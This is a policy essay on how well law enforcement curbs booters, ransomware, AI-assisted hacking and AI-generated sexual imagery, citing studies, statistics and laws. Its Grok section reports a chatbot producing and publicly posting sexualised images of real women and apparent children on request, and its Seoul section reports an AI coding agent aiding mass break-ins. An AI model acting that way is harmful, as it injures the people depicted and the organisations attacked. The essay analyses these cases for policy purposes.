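The best evidence on what enforcement achieves concerns booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month and takes no skill to use, and many customers are teenagers trying to knock opponents out of online games. Many booters bounce their traffic off badly configured servers, so researchers can count attacks by running decoy servers that record attempts to misuse them.

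Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used these records to compare several kinds of police action. They modelled the number of attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019:

*log(expected attacks) = baseline + trend + season + β × intervention*

The last term applies only in the weeks after a police action, and the proportional change in attacks is *e*^β − 1. For the FBI's operation in December 2018, β was −0.393, so there were about 32% fewer attacks than expected from the trend and the season. The final column of the table gives each fall as a share of a year's attacks. For example, a 32% fall for 10 weeks prevents about 6% of a year's attacks.

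| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Share of a year's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Court sentences a member of the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 1% |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1% |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai malware, and other police actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 6% |
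| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6% |

After a phone call with an FBI agent, the owner of the discussion site HackForums closed the section where booters advertised. This was one of the easiest measures to carry out, and its effect lasted the longest. Attacks also fell after some well-publicised sentencings, but not after others.

The researchers looked for unusual dips in attacks, then checked which events came just before them. There were more than a dozen police actions in the period, so some of the matches could be coincidences. The study is more convincing about a British advertising campaign, for which the United States serves as a rough control group. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements, shown only in Britain, warning people who searched for booters that such attacks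 are illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing at about 60% of the American rate. During the campaign, the growth stopped in Britain and sped up in the United States.

Collier and colleagues called the effect of the advertisements "clear and lasting". But *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, reports that the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and that similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Still, the British campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, so the police could have afforded to continue it.

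### What happens when police come back

Vu and colleagues studied a much larger operation. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains, or web addresses, of 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Twenty-five returned, half of them within 19 hours. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. The operators had learned to prepare, and those seized twice typically reopened one hour after registering a new domain.

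The reopened booter sites had 80% to 90% less traffic than the originals, although they usually kept almost the same name. The first wave of takedowns cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for at most about six weeks, and the second had no clear effect. Even the estimate for the first wave may be too high, because attacks often dip at Christmas anyway. In two of the four datasets, attacks had also fallen significantly the year before, when there were no takedowns.

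If a police operation cuts attacks by 30% for six weeks, it prevents about 3.5% of a year's attacks. To keep attacks that low all year, the police would need about nine equally successful operations. The failure of the second wave suggests that later ones would achieve less, since the operators most easily frightened had already left by then.

Attacks recovered even though the seized sites didn't, so customers must have gone elsewhere. Criminologists call it displacement when misuse moves to another tool, service or country instead of ending. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites visited more than one of them, so they already knew of alternatives. The recovery came mainly from small new booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp and colleagues, 2019) reported the same pattern after the FBI's 2018 operation, when a replacement for one seized site became one of the million most visited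 websites within three days. According to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), victims were no better off because the badly configured servers that booters exploit were probably still online. Collier and colleagues, however, found that attacks fell, and suggest that Kopp's team saw a smaller effect because it studied only four months and couldn't adjust for seasonal changes.

Research on dark markets, hidden websites that sell drugs and stolen data, has reached similar conclusions. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy et al., 2020) uses Bitcoin payment records to study 24 unexpected market closures. Users moved quickly to other markets after every closure, whether police had raided the market or its owners had run off with the money. The most active users were the most likely to move.

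In 2017, Dutch police tried to exploit displacement by secretly taking over a market called Hansa shortly before American authorities closed its larger rival, AlphaBay. Many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, where the police were watching them. The NCA used a gentler version of this tactic against booters, setting up fake ones that warned people who registered. The fake sites received only 7,001 visits in about two months, but discussion of police traps spread on HackForums, and users there talked more about the risk of arrest than they had five years earlier.

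Booter customers were easy to frighten partly because they were careless about hiding their identities. Only 2.3% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, a service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, an anonymity network. In April 2026 police took this approach much further, seizing 53 domains and emailing warnings to 75,000 people, according to headlines collected by the security company Aviatrix. Such a warning may well deter a careless teenager, but it is less likely to deter a professional criminal, who already knows that hacking is illegal.

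### LockBit and Operation Endgame

Ransomware groups have much more money at stake than booters, and many of their leaders live where Western police can't arrest them. The BKA therefore combines prosecution with confiscating money, disabling servers and publicly naming people to ruin their reputation among other criminals, as heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation* explains.

The police operation against LockBit combined arrests, takedowns and economic sanctions. LockBit rented its ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and gave the group a share of each ransom. In February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and their partners seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and had two people arrested in Poland and Ukraine. They also took over the website where LockBit published stolen files and used it to mock the group, but LockBit had a new site within a week.

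The damage to LockBit's reputation lasted longer. The NCA found files belonging to victims who had paid the group to delete them, which gave later victims a good reason not to pay. In May 2024 the agency reported that active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69 and that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. These figures come from the agency that led the operation and don't show how many affiliates joined another group.

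LockBit was still the fourth most common ransomware in Germany in 2025. Some of those attacks may not have involved the group, because someone leaked the program for building its ransomware in 2022 and other criminals have used it since. An operation against LockBit's servers could not stop them from using the leaked program.

Operation Endgame, which European and North American police began in 2024, targets the malware that gets criminals into a victim's computer before the ransomware arrives. According to Uren, several of its targets came back:

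| Malware | Time until it returned |
|---|---|
| SystemBC | Within three months |
| Bumblebee | About five months |
| DanaBot | Within six months |

A return after five months is a much better result than a return after 19 hours, but the two aren't directly comparable because a booter can reopen by buying a new domain, whereas the owner of a malware network has to rebuild servers and infect computers again. Police targeted Bumblebee again in May 2025. In June 2026 they disrupted another network, SocGholish, by taking down 106 servers and domains and removing malware from 14,971 websites. Cleaning infected websites should have a more lasting effect than seizing a domain, because the criminals have to break into each site again.

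Most of the evidence that takedowns cause criminals lasting difficulty comes from the security company Proofpoint. After police took down some password-stealing programs, criminals moved to one called Rhadamanthys. Police disrupted Rhadamanthys in November 2025, and its customers had to spend time fitting a replacement into their attacks. Proofpoint also saw malware sellers become more suspicious and set stricter rules about who could buy from them. Without a comparison group, however, it is unclear how many attacks this distrust prevented.

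Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) credits police with shutting down two ransomware groups, 8Base and BlackSuit. A third, BlackBasta, collapsed because of internal quarrels. Two other groups, Akira and SafePay, mostly replaced them in Germany. Victims there reported 1,041 ransomware attacks in 2025, 10% more than in 2024.

### Why fewer victims pay

Ransom payments might be a better test of enforcement than the number of attacks, because criminals care about income. The BKA cites figures from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, on the share of victims that pay.

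| Year | Victims that paid |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 49% |
| 2022 | 41% |
| 2023 | 37% |
| 2024 | 30% |
| 2025 | 24% |

The share of Coveware's clients who paid a ransom fell by 12 percentage points in the two years before the LockBit operation and 13 in the two years after it began, so these figures don't show that the operation caused a large additional fall. Better backups, stricter insurers and a growing belief that criminals won't keep their promises could also explain the decline. Police may have strengthened that belief by revealing that LockBit hadn't deleted victims' files. Coveware's clients also aren't a random sample of victims. In Germany, only 7% of victims told the police that they had paid.

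Total payments haven't fallen as steadily. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware groups received about $1.25 billion in 2023 and roughly $800 million in 2024. The BKA reports that the total stayed at about that level in 2025 because the average payment rose as the number of payments fell. Early estimates also tend to rise as researchers discover more of the criminals' accounts.

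Ransom payments in Germany rose 93% in 2025 to $15.5 million, even though a smaller share of victims paid. At an average of $456,335, that total represents only about 34 payments, so a few large ones could account for much of the rise. This makes such a figure a poor basis for judging any police operation.

### Suspects abroad

Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens for trial abroad. Russia's constitution and China's extradition law both forbid it. Prosecutors can still formally charge a suspect they cannot arrest. The United States charged Evgeniy Bogachev in 2014 with running a network that stole from bank accounts. His enterprise is believed to have taken more than $100 million, and the FBI offers $3 million for information leading to his arrest, yet he reportedly lives freely in Russia, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Nobody knows whether the charges led him to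 commit fewer crimes.

An indictment makes travel risky for a suspect. The Center for Cybersecurity & Data Intelligence (2019) gives the example of a suspected Russian hacker whom the Czech Republic extradited to the United States in 2018. He was Yevgeniy Nikulin, who broke into LinkedIn and Dropbox in 2012. Czech police arrested him in Prague in 2016, and an American court sentenced him to 88 months in prison in 2020. In 2025, Israel similarly extradited a man accused of writing LockBit's software. These cases suggest that waiting for suspects to travel can work, but Nikulin's sentence came eight years after his crimes, and a suspect who knows about the charges can stay at home. Prosecutors therefore sometimes keep an indictment secret until the suspect travels.

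Collier and colleagues thought that sheltering states weaken the effect of arrests too, but their own results make this doubtful. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly on targets in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia, which they attributed to Russia's approach to extradition. Yet after the FBI's December 2018 operation, attacks on Russian targets fell by 33%, about as much as elsewhere. The study also records where the victims are rather than the attackers, so it is a poor test of whether a safe haven makes offenders bolder.

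Economic sanctions can harm a suspect's business without an arrest. They freeze any assets within the sanctioning government's reach and forbid people under its jurisdiction to deal with the target. For a ransomware group, the ban matters more than the freeze because it also applies to the group's victims. An American company that pays a group under sanctions can face a fine even if it didn't know who was behind the attack, and insurers and professional negotiators may refuse to help it.

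Groups respond to economic sanctions by hiding who they are. The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in December 2019. Over the next two years, people linked to it used ransomware under a series of new names, and the security company Mandiant reported in 2022 that some had switched to LockBit. Victims could then pay without realising that the money might go to Evil Corp. Having to change names and share income with LockBit was a burden, but the attacks continued. In May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Dmitry Khoroshev, whom they identified as LockBit's leader, which made it legally risky to pay LockBit as well.

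Economic sanctions depend on attribution, so they work best against a group whose brand victims recognise and worst against someone who uses a free tool and demands money under a new name. They do not deter an attacker who wants information instead of a ransom.

### The Seoul arrests

Arrests are easier when the offenders live in the country they attack. On 26 October 2026 Seoul police announced they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from about 90 South Korean organisations, including hospitals, universities and golf clubs. According to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), the alleged ringleader was in custody when the case went to prosecutors.

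*'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026) gives the fullest account. The break-ins began in September 2025. At first the man operated a scanning tool himself, but at the end of August 2026 he began to combine the attack framework ARTEX with an AI coding agent. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that he broke into 60 organisations in the 44 days of this phase, from 31 August to 13 October. He had broken into about 30 in the year before, so his rate rose from between two and three a month to about 40.

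AI probably explains much, but perhaps not all, of the increase. He also stopped choosing his targets carefully, and police can find recent break-ins more easily because the records still exist. The published accounts don't name the language model behind either tool, so this isn't a proven case of misuse of an open-weight model.

He had studied arts and sports and told investigators that he had learned hacking from YouTube and blogs, but from 2019 to 2022 he had carried out simulated attacks for a security company. The police said that AI was lowering the barrier to cybercrime. His case is weak evidence of that because he already had professional experience, but it is good evidence that AI can help one experienced person do the work of a team.

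The group was much less successful at making money. Breaking in had become much faster, but victims were no more willing to pay. The group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, and only one paid, sending 300,000 won (about $230). The group earned nothing from the other 37 unless it also sold the data.

After one victim filed a complaint in June, the police arrested five accomplices between July and September. In early October they arrested a man in his twenties who had allegedly given orders over Telegram. Records of the hacking then led them to the ringleader, whom they arrested on 15 October. The earlier arrests evidently didn't frighten him, because he carried out his fastest series of break-ins while they were going on, but his own arrest ended his attacks.

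Under-reporting also limited the charges. Only 15 of the 90 victims had reported a break-in, so the initial charges covered about 900,000 records, 11% of the total. If South Korea wants penalties to reflect the harm done, it could start by getting the other 75 to report their break-ins.

Seoul police described these as South Korea's first arrests for large-scale hacking with generative AI. Japan had brought smaller cases earlier. In 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man from Kawasaki with no background in computing who had used free AI services to help write ransomware. In December 2025 Japanese police arrested a 17-year-old in Osaka on suspicion of using ChatGPT in an attack that exposed the data of about 7 million customers of an internet café chain. In all these cases, the suspects lived in the country whose police were looking for them. The person who attacked the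 South Korean banks the same autumn, possibly from Guangdong, remains at large.

### When the tool is a file

Booters, LockBit and Rhadamanthys all had operators who ran servers, took payments and answered customers. Somebody who has downloaded ARTEX or the weights of an open model can use them without any such operator. Much of the evidence on takedowns is therefore a poor guide to what will happen with open models.

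The closest precedent is Mirai, malware that took control of large numbers of poorly protected internet-connected devices and used them to flood targets with traffic. In September 2016, one of its developers published the source code on HackForums. Collier and colleagues write that he apparently feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Three weeks later, a network of devices running Mirai attacked the internet company Dyn and caused outages at Twitter, PayPal and Netflix. Police later caught the developers, who helped them with other investigations, but the code was already public. Fear of arrest can therefore lead a developer to spread the tool that police are trying to stop.

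The table gives a judgement of how well each measure carries over.

| Measure | Against a service | Against a downloaded tool |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing sites and servers | Interrupts it for hours to months | Closes one source; installed copies still work |
| Arresting the operator or developer | Can end the service | Stops that person's updates, not the copies |
| Arresting a user | Stops that user | Stops that user |
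| Warning possible users | Slowed growth in attacks on British targets | Could work on beginners, not on committed criminals |
| Cutting off payments | Hurts the operator | Does nothing to a free tool, but can reduce a user's profits |
| Creating distrust | Customers fear that police run the site | Users fear tampered copies, but can check the code |

Payment measures worked against booters. When PayPal closed accounts linked to them, only 11% of one large booter's affected customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. ARTEX's commercial edition might be vulnerable to the same pressure. Refusing to pay ransoms works whatever tool the attacker used, as the Seoul group discovered.

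Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) says police are unlikely to eliminate the booter market, but that it would be a success if booters changed from easy tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals. That is a reasonable aim for a service, because every new address and every lost account makes it harder to use. It is less achievable for a tool that a beginner can install from any of thousands of copies, and a tool like ARTEX gets easier to use as the models improve.

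Many attackers still rent the model, the server or both, so police can act through the companies that run them. Police should seek the companies' records before asking them to close an account, because an attacker who notices the closure may erase any other evidence. Closing accounts would displace some attackers to private copies of smaller models, but those would be slower or less capable.

Warnings are also worth trying with ARTEX, since many consoles belong to security researchers and police can't reasonably raid them all. An email explaining the law costs very little and does almost no harm if the recipient is innocent. Researchers could test this by having police warn a random half of the owners they can contact, then comparing how many of each group's consoles are later used in attacks.

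## Sexual images made with open models

Police have had more than four years to deal with Stable Diffusion, compared with a few months for ARTEX. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in August 2022. People soon used it and its successors to make child sexual abuse images and sexual images of adults who hadn't consented. Governments mostly left the models available and acted on the images, so this is the longest test so far of governing an open model by policing its use.

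### How open models took over

OpenAI kept its image generator, DALL-E 2, on its own computers, but anyone with a suitable home computer could run Stable Diffusion. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of the research, calls the arrival of open image models "a significant step-change" because even people without technical skills could misuse them.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed, first noticed AI-made ones in spring 2023. It then spent a month studying one dark web forum. DailyAI's *Deep fake images of child sex abuse are rising, says new report* states that 2,978 of 11,108 images broke UK law and that Stable Diffusion was the tool users discussed most. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, said in CARE's *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles* (2023) that offenders seemed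 to be running the software on their own computers, which he called "a much harder problem to fix".

Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for a later version, but people could keep using the earlier ones. Casper and colleagues describe how hard it is to recall a released model, and this problem appeared within months of the first release.

The evidence that open models dominate is good but indirect. It comes from what offenders tell each other and what analysts infer, because the IWF doesn't record which model made an image. So nobody can give a reliable percentage.

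### What the yearly counts show

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has the longest series of figures. Its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* gives the 2023 count, and its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives the counts for the next two years. The latest count comes from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

| Period | Reports with realistic AI content | Images | Videos |
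|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | – | – |
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

One report can contain many images. The 2024 image figure is the charity's two-year total of 15,036 minus the 2025 items and the 13 videos.

The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, but enforcement probably wasn't the reason. Several open video models came out that year, and the IWF's analysts saw offenders turn to video. In the first half of 2026 the charity found nearly as many still images as in the whole of 2024.

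The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they count the images found, not all those made. According to its 2024 data, the Internet Watch Foundation has tagged an item as AI-made only when its source or metadata suggested it, which makes realistic images easy to miss. Analysts often recognise an image as artificial only because they already know the victim it depicts, according to the charity's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). As the models improve, the count may miss a growing share of AI-made images.

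AI-made images were still only 1% of the 449,298 child sexual abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation recorded in 2025, according to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-made images. Many depict real children, including known victims of past abuse whose photographs offenders have used to make new images. These images have victims even though no camera was involved in making them.

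### Downloadable models of real people

No comparable count exists for adults. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured the supply of tools instead. They studied Civitai and Hugging Face, where users share altered versions of open image models, including some that produce pictures of one particular person. For ethical reasons, the researchers made no images and relied on each model's name, description and statistics.

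By the end of 2024, Civitai offered 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploads were still rising, with almost 2,400 in December 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. In a separate set of models checked by hand, about 2,080 depicted real people, 96% of them women.

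The tag is misleading because some of these women weren't famous. More than 1,000 AI models carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

These figures don't show how many sexual images people made. One person can download many models, and one model can produce any number of pictures, some of them harmless. Almost 5,000 models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude". Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be vague about what a model was for.

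Civitai's ban covered the sample pictures on a model's page but not the model itself, so an uploader could comply by choosing a modest sample. The site was much stricter about sexual images of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models intended for making abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. A host can evidently enforce a rule when it wants to, at least against models openly advertised for a banned use.

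Banning the busiest uploaders would also have helped. Of the 2,804 accounts that had shared a "Celebrity" model, 1,397 had shared only one. The other half had shared 96% of the models, and one account had shared 975. Few uploaders can have done it for the money, because tips for all the models totaled about $1,500.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment firms. Users then moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, only about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted five months earlier. Unless the rest went to other public sites, the ban made most of these models harder for newcomers to find, though people who already had copies could still use them.

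### Recognising an image somebody has seen before

Once an image circulates, the main method of detection is hash matching. A platform calculates a code for each upload and compares it with a list of codes for known abuse images. The hashes that protect signed metadata change completely if anyone alters the file, which would make them useless against a cropped or resized copy. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar codes. The test is:

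*match if d(a, b) ≤ t*

Here *a* and *b* are the two codes, *d* is the number of positions at which they differ, and *t* is the most differences the platform will accept as a match. Suppose each code is a string of 256 ones and zeros and *t* is 30. A resized copy of a known image might differ from the original at 10 positions, so it matches. Two unrelated pictures differ by chance at about 128 positions, so they don't match.

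Hash matching does not recognize a newly generated image, even if it depicts a victim whose other images are on the list. Analysts need to identify a photograph only once, even if offenders post it 1,000 times, but they need to identify each of 1,000 new images separately. Once analysts identify an image, hash matching still limits its spread, and the IWF adds realistic AI images to the same list as photographs.

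Often the victim has to make that first identification. Report Remove, a British service run by the IWF and Childline, lets people under 18 report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Not all of these images involved AI, and some of the rise may come from more children knowing about the service. Victims' reports also miss images that the victims don't know about and images of wholly invented children.

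Undercover police can reach people who share images privately. In October 2024 an English court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using commercial software to turn photographs of real children, supplied by his customers, into abuse images. Police caught him after he offered to make some for an undercover officer in a chatroom. The sentence also covered encouraging others to rape children, so it doesn't show the likely penalty for making images alone. Police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse of every kind, according to Britain's National Crime Agency, cited in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Few other areas of cybercrime policing lead to nearly as many arrests, partly because the suspects live where the police can arrest them.

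Classifiers could in principle catch images that nobody has reported. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Threat of AI-generated content* argues that EU rules on detection should cover unknown images for this reason. But classifiers make mistakes, and using them on private messages can expose innocent people to accusations of child sexual abuse. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his son for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account. Using classifiers only on public posts, with a trained person checking each result before anyone calls the police, would avoid much of this danger but miss most of what offenders send each other.

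Artificial images make the rest of an investigation harder too. Police may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist. The IWF also describes a "deepfake defence", in which someone who has abused a child claims that a genuine recording came from a model.

### What the law punishes

Some laws punish the person who makes or shares an image, some ban the tool used to make it, and others require platforms to remove it. The table lists the main laws as of December 2026.

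| Law | Acts on | What it covers | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, criminal part | Use | Knowingly publishing intimate images, real or artificial, without consent | May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act, removal part | Platforms | Removing reported images within 48 hours | May 2026 |
| UK intimate-image offences | Use | Sharing artificial sexual images of adults, and now also creating or requesting them | Sharing 2024, creating February 2026 |
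| UK image-generator offence | Tool | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a model for child abuse images | 2026 |
| EU AI Act, new bans | Tool | Selling, supplying or using AI systems that make intimate images without consent, or child abuse images | 2 December 2026 |
| Minnesota's nudification law | Tool | Offering nudification services; victims can sue | August 2026 |

The laws on use apply equally whether an image was made with an open model, with a closed one or by cutting and pasting photographs. The American act punishes publication, so a person who makes an image and never shows it to anyone doesn't break it. Britain also made creating one a crime. Police will seldom learn of an image that stays on a laptop, but the offence is useful when they find one there and can't prove who posted the copies.

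Britain's offence for image generators goes further by covering possession of the model. It carries up to five years in prison, Pandey reports. The offence does not affect ordinary image models because it covers only those made or adapted for abuse images. It also gives hosts a clear reason to remove those models, which they generally lack for language models stripped of their safeguards.

The UK government has also announced plans to let approved organisations test whether models can produce abuse images, because such testing would otherwise risk breaking the law. Companies don't have to allow the tests or share the results. Testing an open model is far more useful before release than afterwards.

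### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Nudification services turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Many run an altered open model on their own servers, which makes them a kind of inference provider. The EU's ban on them took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented.

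The ban also affects general image generators. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers can't put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such images, for example abuse detection. National authorities and the EU's AI Office can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, depending on the offender's size. Victims can complain to these bodies or go to court.

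It is unclear how the ban applies to open models. A company that offers an image generator as a finished product has to include safeguards, but users who download it may be able to remove them, and it isn't obvious that removable safeguards are adequate. A file of weights alone may not count as an AI system, since the Commission treats it as only a component under the marking rules. The AI Act also generally exempts purely personal use, which leaves individuals mainly subject to national criminal law, and that varies by country. The IWF notes that AI-made child abuse images aren't illegal in every member state, and EU countries have until June 2027 to make sharing sexual deepfakes of adults a crime. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. It should use the guidelines to clarify at least whether removable safeguards are adequate and whether weights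 alone count as an AI system.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). These requests may achieve more than the fines, because an anonymous developer abroad can ignore a regulator but gets most customers through app stores, search engines or advertisements.

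### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

Since 19 May 2026, platforms in the United States have had to remove an intimate image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe $5.3 million (FTC, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

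The FTC wrote to at least 15 large companies before the deadline and sent warnings to a dozen companies the day after it. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the criminal part of the act. These early steps don't show how quickly platforms now remove images or how many victims benefit.

Critics of the removal duty worry about false requests. A platform has two days to decide, and faces a large penalty if it wrongly keeps an image but none if it removes a lawful one in good faith. It will probably remove most images that people complain about, and the act gives the person who posted them no right of reply. A politician could file a false request to remove an embarrassing but genuine photograph. Requiring platforms to notify the poster and reconsider after removal would reduce this risk without delaying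 removals.

The duty suits open models because the victim doesn't have to know how someone made the image. But it starts only when a victim complains, and it does nothing about copies on a private phone or a site that ignores American law.

### The right to keep an image at home

American law may protect some of these images if they are kept privately at home. In 2024 federal agents arrested Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man who had used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic sexual images of children. They learned of him because Instagram had reported his account for distributing some of the images. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending some to a child under 16.

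On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that the possession charge was unconstitutional. According to PACT's *Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026), the ruling protects people who possess AI-made images at home if the images don't depict a particular child. The court relied on two Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on computer-made images of child abuse, partly because no child had been abused to make them. The government had argued in that case that such images encourage abusers and make it harder to prosecute people who have real ones. According to law.co, the appeals court held that precedent had already ruled out every argument the government now made.

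The case for reconsidering is stronger than it was in 2002. The IWF's trained analysts now struggle to tell artificial images from real ones, a difficulty that was largely a prediction then. Some offenders also adapt their models with photographs of real abuse, so an image that shows no particular child may still derive from the abuse of real children. According to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026), one of the judges agreed that precedent decided the case but wrote that courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance. However, *Stanley* protects people from government searches of their homes for forbidden thoughts and pictures, and an exception for one repugnant kind of image could be hard to confine.

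The ruling binds federal courts in only three states and left Anderegg's other charges in place. It doesn't protect images of an identifiable child or settle cases about receiving images. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children argued that they depicted no real child. Another appeals court rejected this defence because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. In practice, the ruling means that American prosecutors trying to punish misuse will usually need evidence that an offender made, shared or received the images. Anderegg's case suggests that this evidence often exists, because sharing images gets offenders noticed.

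### Operation Cumberland and the suits against apps

The largest known police operation against AI-made child abuse images began in November 2024, when Danish police arrested a man who ran a website where people paid a token sum to see images he had generated. On 26 February 2025, police in 19 countries moved against his customers in Operation Cumberland. They identified 273 suspects, searched 33 houses and made 25 arrests, according to Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Information passed on by the EU police agency Europol led to at least one later arrest, in the Bosnian city of Banja Luka.

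The 25 arrests amount to 9% of the suspects. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports that, according to Europol, missing national laws had made the work "exceptionally challenging". Europol hasn't said how many of the suspects the courts later punished. The operation also depended on a list of a website's paying members, which police wouldn't have had if the man had given his images away on an encrypted chat service.

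In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, brought a civil suit against the owners of 16 nudification websites, without knowing who some of them were. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of them were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. That is a good result for a single lawsuit by a city. But a site that only blocks Californians is still open to everybody else, and $100,000 may be less than a popular site earns.

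In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind an app called CrushAI in Hong Kong, after the company had repeatedly got advertisements past Meta's checks. 404 Media had reported in January that one of the CrushAI sites got about 90% of its traffic from Facebook and Instagram. Meta asked the court only to stop the company from advertising on its platforms, so the app could keep operating even if Meta won. But if the traffic figure was right, Meta could have cut off most of that site's traffic without going to court, by checking advertisements properly.

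### Grok, a model with an owner

The case of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what regulators can do when a model has an operator. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children. The estimate includes images of people in underwear or swimwear, and the group couldn't tell how many showed real people who hadn't consented.

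Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. xAI limited image-making on X to paying users on 9 January, and within another week it said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters could still get such images in early February. Even so, a single company had changed what its model did for millions of users in under three weeks, a result no regulator could get for Stable Diffusion.

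Grok, a closed model, also made misuse easier than open models do. Someone with an open model has to install it, learn to use it and find somewhere to post the image. Grok users only had to type a sentence, and Grok generated the image and posted it. Keeping the weights private protects people only if the company, or a regulator, uses the control this gives it.

xAI has since fought the laws as well. It asked a court to block Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, and the court refused, Sunil (2026), in *New Minnesota law bans AI ‘nudification’ apps*, reports. Companies like xAI can at least be sued under such a law. The makers of an altered open model may be anonymous.

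### Has the harm fallen?

No published evidence shows that any of these measures has reduced the number of victims. The IWF called 2025 its worst year on record for child sexual abuse material of all kinds, and its count of AI images has risen sharply since. The rate at which British children report faked images has more than doubled. More offenders, better detection and greater awareness could all raise these numbers, so they don't prove that enforcement failed either.

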